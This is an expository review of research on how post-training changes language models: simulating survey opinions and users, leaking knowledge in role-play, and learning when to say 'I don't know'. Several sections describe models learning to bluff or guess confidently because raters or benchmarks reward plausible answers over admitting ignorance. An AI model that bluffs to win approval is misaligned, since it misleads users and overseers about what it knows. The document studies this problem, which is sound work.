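Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' opinions were closest to those of people who were moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, educated and wealthy. One of these models, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. The researchers call this almost a caricature, because real Democrats' opinions vary much more.

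But text-davinci-003 matched liberals less closely than the base model davinci did, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.77. The score for very conservative people dropped further, from 0.77 to 0.66. Liberals became its closest group because their score fell least. The two models also differ in ways other than RLHF, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models, so human feedback doesn't always cause such a shift.

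The scoring also favours models that spread their probability widely. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers. A model that puts all its probability on the first answer scores 0.67, while a model that gives every answer 25% scores 0.83 without using any information about public opinion. Ada, a small OpenAI base model, scored highest for every ideology and income group, but unlike the other models, it didn't improve when the prompt described the group. Its high scores may therefore come more from spreading its probability widely than from modelling the public well.

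The group whose opinions text-davinci-003 matched best also varied by topic. On average, the group it matched best overall was its best match on 57.5% of topics, about the same as davinci's 56.2%. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives. This is evidence against the idea that feedback gave it the opinions of one recognisable kind of person.

To test whether prompts could change whose views the models expressed, the researchers asked them to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved modestly towards those of the group, but they still matched some groups better than others.

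Newer models have not solved the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer survey questions as 640 different people. The results differed from the real population's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6 Sol was 31 points off, compared with 30 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. No model got the direction of demographic differences right in even half of 110 comparisons.

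Part of that error may come from the sampling method, which always took the model's most probable answer. If 60% of people like a certain persona would choose A, and the model's probabilities matched that, every such persona would still choose A. The study also compares finished models only with people, not with the same models before post-training, so it can't show how much of the error post-training caused.

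Collapse also depends on the question. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which simulates respondents from different cultures, GPT-4o's answers did not vary on one question where people's answers differed substantially. On another, its answers varied slightly more than people's did. Tülu 3 also collapsed on the first question, even though the researchers had fine-tuned it on survey answers to simulate respondents.

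*SimBench* (2025), which compares 45 models on 20 datasets of human behaviour, found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. But even the best models had limited ability, and they did worse when asked to simulate specific demographic groups. Alignment training also made models worse at simulating diverse opinions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found that giving a model information about a participant did not improve its predictions of that person.

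A model that simulates a survey poorly may still be able to estimate its results. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes emulating respondents one at a time from estimating what share of them would give each answer. It cites earlier work in which models described the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through sampling. A model could therefore estimate correctly that a third of a group disagrees with the majority, yet never portray a member who does.

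### Several views in one answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways in which a model can reflect many views. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, a steerable one adopts a particular perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Training can improve one of these while weakening another.

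*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) asked Llama 2 models disputed yes-or-no questions, five times each. The base model mostly took one side, and the side varied between samples. The aligned versions presented both sides much more often, and their answers to the same question were more alike. A single answer from the assistant therefore covers more views, but the assistant reports these as other people's opinions from its own standpoint, and sampling it many times produces fewer distinct speakers.

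RLHF can also directly reward pluralistic answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model this way. The result therefore depends on the reward as well as the method, although such training doesn't make the model speak as many different people.

### Can further training restore the range?

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) on over 90 tasks. In many of them, the model had to infer one person's tastes or opinions from a few examples and predict that person's next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly raised it in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. So the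 tuned models could still learn from examples, but they had trouble when the examples called for a particular person's answer instead of a correct one.

Another test compared the models' probabilities with known distributions, including survey answers and draws from an urn. The instruction-tuned model was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn task.

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, uses the ordinary next-token loss. Each training text describes a task and then lists many answers from the same person or source in random order, and the loss counts only the answers. Because several answers are possible at each point, the model does best by spreading its probability over them correctly and adjusting as it sees more examples. The researchers normally started from the base model but also tried the instruction-tuned one. The table gives averages over the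 three model families.

| Model | Distance from target distribution | Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 33.4 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The base model's low count in the last column comes from invalid answers, since the prompt described the task but gave no examples.

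The bottom row is good evidence that instruction tuning mostly changes a model's default behavior. Training on about 39,000 texts brought the instruction-tuned models level with models that had never been instruction-tuned, on test data from sources not used in the training. That training could hardly have taught them from scratch how people answer all those other questions. However, Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, so the experiment doesn't show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good sample of the public.

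### Writing the user's side of a conversation

Developers often test assistants by having another model play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants play users badly, and that better assistants can be worse at it. They trained UserLM-8b from an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given the conversation so far and a summary of what the user wanted, the model learned to predict either the user's next message or that the user would end the conversation.

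They then compared it with assistants that had instructions to behave like a user, including to make occasional typing errors and reveal information gradually.

| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 1 | 64 | no figure |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote it | 3 | 80 | 90 |
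| Staying in the user's role | 39 | 94 | no figure |
| Sticking to the user's aim | 71 | 95 | no figure |

In the test of staying in role, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. When playing the user, GPT-4o supplied an answer in 61% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 20%, so the stronger assistant was worse at staying in the role of someone who needs help. But real users might sometimes guess too, and there is no human figure for comparison.

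Assistants' test results depended heavily on which model simulated the user. As an assistant for mathematics and programming, GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when GPT-4o also played the user, but in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real users attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b also often left out details or added demands that weren't part of the task, so some of the drop could come from a small model's mistakes.

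Comparing starting models gives some evidence of a more lasting loss. The user model had a perplexity of 27.25 on a separate set of conversations when trained from an 8-billion-parameter assistant, compared with 14.92 or less when trained from the base model. Spectrum Tuning had nearly erased the difference between starting points, but its tests of distribution used short answers from a fixed list, and whole messages depend on many more habits of wording.

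Kang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and task-oriented dialogues. On the Reddit threads and AI chats, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, where 1 means that human and model text are indistinguishable. The instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. In one travel-planning dialogue, the assistant opened by asking how the user was. The human user and the base model playing that role each said they were fine and thanked it, while the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. It had turned its private list of preferences into a clear request, which would be good practice for an assistant.

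Some evidence favours the assistant models. Naous and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter base model predicted real users' messages worse than the matching assistant, with a perplexity of 48 compared with 21 when both were given the user's aim. Training on the chat format may have helped the assistant. Base models also stray from the subject and from the user's goals.

Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two in a "tandem" method, in which a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant picks one without editing it. In task-oriented dialogues, the method produced sequences of requests, answers and other moves that were closer to human ones than those from either kind of model alone, and its messages were almost as varied as the base model's. This suggests that post-trained models can often recognise a suitable human message even when they wouldn't write it.

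### Playing someone who doesn't know

To play a particular person, a model also has to leave out what that person wouldn't know. *TimeChara* (2024) tested models playing characters at fixed points in a story and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave away later events. In its example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions that Ginny Weasley is his wife.

Models don't reliably ignore later events when told to. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, telling them to disregard anything they knew from after a certain date. A 52% performance gap remained between pretended and real ignorance. Writing out their reasoning didn't remove the models' advantage from later knowledge, even when the reasoning didn't mention later events. Models optimised for reasoning were worse at pretending not to know.

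A model can also deny knowing something while still using it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of an obscure item, such as psyllium husk. Across 96 questions to each of two models, the personas never claimed to know such items. In a separate experiment with five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, the personas rated real items with favourable records 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb".

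That effect is small compared with the effect of real expertise. Expert personas rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones, so the instruction suppressed most of the knowledge. Some of the remaining 0.32 may not reflect knowledge, because a person who had never heard of either product might also trust a real name more than an invented one. The researchers did not test this on people.

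The most recent and detailed test, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), gives mixed results. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, in front of a character who speaks no Spanish. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a matching scene that hid a different fact, and subtracted the rate at which replies mentioned that other fact.

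After this correction, 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still revealed what the character couldn't know. They did so in 67% of replies when the character couldn't understand the speech and in 72% when it couldn't hear it. Ten of them usually answered correctly when asked whether the character had understood. Five of six proprietary models rarely revealed such speech in the same tests. GPT-6 Sol did so in at most 1% of replies and Claude Opus 5.5 in at most 5.4%, and both almost always passed on what the character was allowed to know. When the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, Claude Sonnet 5.5 revealed the speech in 26% of replies, but this fell to 3% when the model reasoned at greater length. So some current models can avoid revealing what a character doesn't know, and more reasoning helped Sonnet do this, unlike in the forecasting study.

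This skill is fragile in some models. Gemma 4 31B's leak rate rose from 0% to 62% when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's description, and a combination of changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0% to 21%. Larger models don't necessarily leak less. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the rate rose from 14% at 0.8 billion parameters to 83% at 9 billion.

When Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as often as when they played the character. Zhang suggests that the models are continuing the scene as a novelist would, since fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what characters miss. If so, the leaks come from an author's view of the whole scene, which is wider than the character's, and not from the Assistant's viewpoint. When Zhang gave the models only what the character could perceive, the leaks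 stopped.

Zhang did not test base models, so the study can't show whether post-training made the problem better or worse. Kang and colleagues say that both base and instruction-tuned models struggle to "unknow" facts, but give no measurements. They add that base models make typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. So even before post-training, models seem to fall short of an ideal predictor of less informed people.

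## Why might rewards teach a model to say "I don't know"?

A model playing an uninformed character has to leave out things that the network has stored, whereas the Assistant has to avoid claiming things that the network hasn't stored. In an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team behind ChatGPT, argued that imitation can't teach a model when to admit ignorance, but that reinforcement learning can. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set out the argument at greater length the same month, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

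### Imitating an answer the model lacks

Schulman describes a pretrained network as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as training in how to use them. The Decoder, a news site that reported on his talk, gives two of his examples. If the network has already stored the genre of *Star Wars*, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to answer from stored facts. But suppose the pretraining text never mentioned the spin-off film about Han Solo. Training the network to give the correct title, "Solo", then teaches it to produce a title that sounds right, because it has no stored fact to base the answer on.

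Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks like summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When a training example gives an answer the model doesn't know, he argues, the model may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn a general habit of answering whether or not it knows. Trainers want the model to learn general habits, so this problem gets worse as the training works better. They can't just remove the harmful examples, because they don't know which answers the model already knows.

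A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the reverse problem:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator answers | It learns to state what it knows | It learns to invent |
| The demonstrator says "I don't know" | It learns to withhold what it knows | It learns to abstain |

Leo Gao made a similar point in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that imitates someone better informed than itself becomes overconfident, and one that imitates someone worse informed becomes underconfident.

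Goldberg extends this argument to fine-tuning one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), as many developers were then doing with the output of OpenAI's GPT models. Because the two models have learned different facts, the student learns to invent answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and may learn to decline questions that only the student could answer. Schulman likewise predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more. Developers still use this method, as they did for the Think version of OLMo 3.

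Reinforcement learning instead scores answers that the model writes. Invented answers are usually wrong, so a model that habitually invents them scores badly over many questions. It should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain, without anyone having to list what it knows. Goldberg's claim that this argument "provably holds" is too strong, because it is a prediction about how networks generalise from examples, which only experiments can test.

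Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised examples of "I don't know". Schulman similarly proposes including examples in the fine-tuning data that express uncertainty, question a premise or admit a mistake, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do these things.

### When does answering pay?

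Suppose that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns $a$, and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)c$$

Answering therefore pays better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}$$

| Reward for "I don't know" ($a$) | Cost of a wrong answer ($c$) | Answering pays when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
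| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |

The top row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself teach a model to abstain. If errors and abstentions both score 0, even a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The simplest form of RLVR uses this scoring. The bottom row shows that penalising errors doesn't help either if "I don't know" receives the same penalty. Goldberg recommends a high reward for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors, but he warns that the balance is hard to find and that the model may overuse "I don't know".

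The threshold depends on the model being unable to learn every answer separately. The formula for $p^*$ always raises the probability of a right answer relative to "I don't know" if the right answer scores higher. With a weak enough penalty, the ideal model would give the right answer instead of abstaining on any training question for which the reference model gave that answer some probability. A real network has to apply one rule to many questions, including new ones, and the threshold describes the best such rule. To follow it, the network also needs some internal signal of how likely it is to be right.

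### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim about imitation on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To test what the model knew, they ran it 170 times on each question, varying the sample questions in the prompt. They classed the 36% of questions it never answered correctly as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

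The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance on separate questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and had become worse at other questions. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end, and accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not appear in the training data.

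Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning can simply add the missing fact to the network. Gekhman and colleagues found evidence that it can, but that the model learns new facts slowly and becomes less accurate on other facts as it does. They think the most likely cause of this lost accuracy is the one Schulman described, that the model learns to give answers without a basis in its knowledge.

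New facts might instead overwrite old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same decline in three open models and then tried to separate the explanations. They trained a model to place fictional locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the training taught a habit of inventing, the names and the codes should have done similar harm. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 percentage points for the names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the names and at most 4 for the codes.

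This is good evidence that most of the harm comes from interference between similar names, so Gekhman and colleagues' result supports Schulman's argument less than it first seemed to. But the evidence doesn't refute his argument, which is about questions the model could never answer. Both studies count wrong answers to questions it used to get right. A model might also learn to invent countries for codes without extending the habit to ordinary names.

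Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 examples of realistic instruction data, which lowered its accuracy on a set of known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model, accuracy rose to 85.2%. They compare this penalty to the one in RLHF, so RLHF's penalty may also protect stored facts, independently of any reward for honesty.

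### What happens with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Kang and colleagues of the previous section, tested the argument more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, because some of their models could abstain. They propose that a network can't find the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, so it learns the response that works best on average across all such questions. It then gives that response when it is later asked another unfamiliar question.

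In a multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, researchers arranged the training data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the correct letter was.

They then fine-tuned the model on trivia questions in three ways. When every training question came with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model abstained no longer depended on how familiar a question was. This last result is the best evidence for Schulman's premise,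 because it suggests that a model can learn to say "I don't know" from any examples but learns when to say it only if the examples match its own knowledge.

The reinforcement learning experiment changed only the reward for abstaining. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. In one version "I don't know" also scored −3, so answering had the higher expected score at any chance of success, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. In the other version "I don't know" scored 0, so answering had the higher expected score only above a 60% chance of success, and the model increasingly abstained. Both versions used the same algorithm, so the difference in behaviour came from the scoring.

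Longer answers need a different approach, because a biography can mix true and false details. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each correct fact and took away 3 for each false one, so leaving out a doubtful detail improved the expected score. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so they trained reward models to predict the scores. A reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 greatly overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects, because its training data included high scores for claims it couldn't check. They trained another reward model on answers from its own base model. The base model's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, and this reward model didn't overrate them.

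Reinforcement learning with the more cautious reward model produced fewer false facts than supervised fine-tuning and at least as many true ones. When the researchers asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and its owner Jimmy. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. However, each model was trained for one narrow task, and the theory covers completely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

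### Can imitation teach abstention too?

Kang and colleagues' trivia results already contradict Goldberg's claim that trainers must use reinforcement learning. *R-Tuning* (2023) turned supervised training in abstention into a general method. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, trainers find the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to answer them with an expression such as "I don't know". In tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, those trained with *R-Tuning* were much more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinarily fine-tuned models were on all the questions.

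Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on training data in which half the facts were unknown to the model. Without relabelling, the model answered every question and got 43.0% right. After they relabelled the unknown facts as "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Longer training lowered accuracy to 38.8% without relabelling. With relabelling, the model answered slightly fewer questions but still got 61.8% of them right.

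These methods do require trainers to check the model's own answers, which ordinary imitation does not. Checking can take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to classify their questions, and a new model would need new labels. Goldberg also uses "reinforcement learning" loosely, for any method that relies on an external scoring function. *R-Tuning* arguably qualifies, since trainers grade the model's answers before writing the labels. Goldberg is still right that trainers have to find out what the model knows, either beforehand or through the scores.

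*R-Tuning* also shows that a model can learn to abstain through ordinary next-token training. Suppose the model gets 30% of a certain kind of question wrong, and trainers relabel those with "I don't know". To predict the labels well, the model should give "I don't know" a probability of about 30% on similar questions. The trained model still predicts text, but trainers have written that text to match the model's own knowledge. Abstaining at the right times is therefore evidence that a model speaks from a limited perspective, but not that it has stopped predicting text.

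### Raters who can't check the answer

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs on certain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the base model. This fits Schulman's argument, but another result in the paper seems to conflict with it. One reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that, according to a chart in the paper, the models with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than the models with RLHF. If imitation teaches models to make things up and rewards discourage it, the models with RLHF should have done so less often.

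Another reader replied that the chart combines models of several sizes, and that the supervised model did better only at the largest, 175 billion parameters. This is a weak defence, because the largest model is the most relevant to commercial assistants. A stronger reply is that the paper measured made-up information only on tasks such as summarising, where the whole answer should come from the supplied text, and Goldberg explicitly excludes those tasks from his argument. The figures therefore show that RLHF doesn't reduce every kind of made-up information, but they don't measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question.

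Schulman saw a more serious problem with human feedback, which is that RLHF relies on what human raters find convincing, and they may lack the information to check a claim. In an interview during the same visit, he told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the models learn to produce a message that "gets high approval from a human reader". He also criticised the usual reward model because it learns which of two answers is better but gets no effective signal about how much better.

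Under the preference formula from the first section, the raters' preferences determine when answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know". Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer a right answer over "I don't know" 95% of the time. If they spot most errors, they might prefer "I don't know" over a wrong answer 90% of the time. The reward gaps are then about 2.9 and 2.2, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 43%. If the raters miss many errors and prefer "I don't know" over a wrong answer only 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 12%. If they prefer the wrong answer more than half the time, because it sounds helpful, answering always has the higher expected reward.

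These thresholds also don't depend on how much harm an error does. If 90% of raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong film title and 90% prefer it to a wrong drug dose, the reward model learns the same reward gap for both. RLHF can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance or to bluff, depending on what the raters notice and prefer.

### Why a good predictor guesses

Invented answers may have sources other than imitation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining can lead a base model to guess, even before any fine-tuning. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

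Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one by one. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears there only once. A statistical rule devised by Alan Turing then estimates that about 20% of birthday statements in further text would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A good predictor has to give probability to such statements, but it can't tell which dates are right, so nearly all the dates it generates for those people will be wrong.

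For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training statements whose fact appears only once, and $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives high probability, it is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the corpus.

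For birthdays, $E$ is 364. With a billion training statements and $s$ at 20%, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so the model must be wrong at least 19% of the time, less $\delta$. With only a million statements, this lower bound drops below 8%, so it is informative only for large collections of facts.

A model could avoid all these errors by always saying "I don't know". But people who write about birthdays usually state them, so such a model would predict their text badly and $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that the pretraining loss pushes $\delta$ towards zero. The pressure to guess therefore comes from predicting text well, not from writing one token at a time, since the proof applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text. Post-training can make a model abstain instead, but the model then predicts ordinary text less well.

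The proof assumes that the corpus contains no errors, and the errors in real corpora would make things worse. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used a more artificial idea of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, that version counted a statement as a fact if it could appear in the kind of documents used for training. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

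Scott Alexander makes a similar argument for a general audience in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares a model to a student who gains nothing by leaving an exam question blank. A student who wrote "John Smith" for every unknown name would occasionally be right, but most people would be too embarrassed to try. A model isn't embarrassed, and pretraining has rewarded it trillions of times for guessing. Alexander therefore thinks the interesting question is why models sometimes don't hallucinate, and his answer is that companies reduce guessing during post-training.

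The comparison to an exam explains why false answers sound so plausible, but it isn't exact. The pretraining loss penalizes misplaced confidence, although Alexander says that pretraining doesn't punish wrong guesses. If a model has no information about a birthday, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of about 5.9, while putting 99% on one date gives an average loss of about 10.5. The best predictor therefore spreads its probability across the dates. The answer becomes a confident falsehood when the software draws one date and adds it to the text, because the sentence then presents that date as fact and the reader can't see the other 364.

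### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also try to explain why hallucination survives post-training. They examined ten widely used language model tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a false claim. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

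Gekhman and colleagues' models show how much this can matter. The table gives their results at the early stopping point, converted to shares of all questions, and adds the score under two grading rules.

| Labels for unknown facts in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, errors cost 0 | Score, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0 | −14.0 |
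| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 36.3 | 13.9 |

The relabelled model makes less than half as many errors, but it also gives about seven fewer right answers per hundred questions. It would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. It would score higher if the penalty for an error were more than about a fifth of the credit for a right answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose fixing existing tests by including a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the decision rule from earlier with $a = 0$, solved for the penalty. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Because the instructions include the target, one model could do well at every setting by answering more freely when the penalty is lower.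 Testers could check whether it does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across targets.

The influence of benchmarks on training is less certain. A benchmark doesn't change a model's parameters, but developers may choose methods and versions that score well, and RLVR often uses the same right-or-wrong checks as a reward, so some influence is plausible. Kalai and colleagues don't measure it, though, and co-author Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The rise in confidently stated errors over Tülu 3's later training stages fits their explanation. Testing whether the scoring caused that rise would require repeating those stages with some credit for "I don't know".

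## How does a model tell what it knows from what it does not?

Researchers have found signals in base models that could indicate when a model should abstain, and changing these signals in chat models changes whether the model declines to answer. But many of these signals respond mainly to whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without having stored the fact the user wants.

### Training a model to predict its own success

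Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained base models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate whether they could answer a question. They gave each model trivia questions and sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then gave the network a new output that returns a single probability, and fine-tuned the whole network to predict the labels. The model makes this estimate from the question alone, before it writes an answer.

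The estimates' score is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a question it usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table gives results for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four kinds of task.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
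| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped a great deal with arithmetic but only a little with the other new tasks. The probabilities were also often wrong on new tasks, usually too low. On story passages, the model trained on trivia gave nearly everything a low probability.

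The estimates did respond sensibly to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

A model could do well on these tests by judging how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. On the 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. So each model's estimates reflected its own knowledge, but only slightly. The models' pretraining data partly overlapped,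 which made them harder to tell apart.

The researchers fine-tuned the whole network, so their results show that a base model can learn to estimate its own success, not that it already does so. Training used trivia questions, but the model's estimates also worked on arithmetic. Trivia could hardly have taught the model which sums it can do, which suggests that the training drew on something already in the network.

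### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an existing signal without training the model to report one. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

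They then used sparse autoencoders trained on the base models to examine the activity at the last token of each name. For each feature they calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known names on which the feature is active, and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names. A feature with a score near 1 responds almost only to known names, and one with a score near −1 almost only to unknown names. To find general signals, they chose the features that still separated the names well on whichever of the four types suited them least.

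The chosen known-name feature responds to the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the chosen unknown-name feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues next asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it declined to answer. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every time, and it could also refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

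*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines these two features and distinguishes between steering a model with a feature and showing that the model uses it. The distinction matters here because Ferrando and colleagues steered very hard, with an addition about twice as large as the network's usual activity at that layer. They found better evidence of use in another experiment, where refusals fell sharply after they edited the chat model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name feature. The feature came from the base model, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

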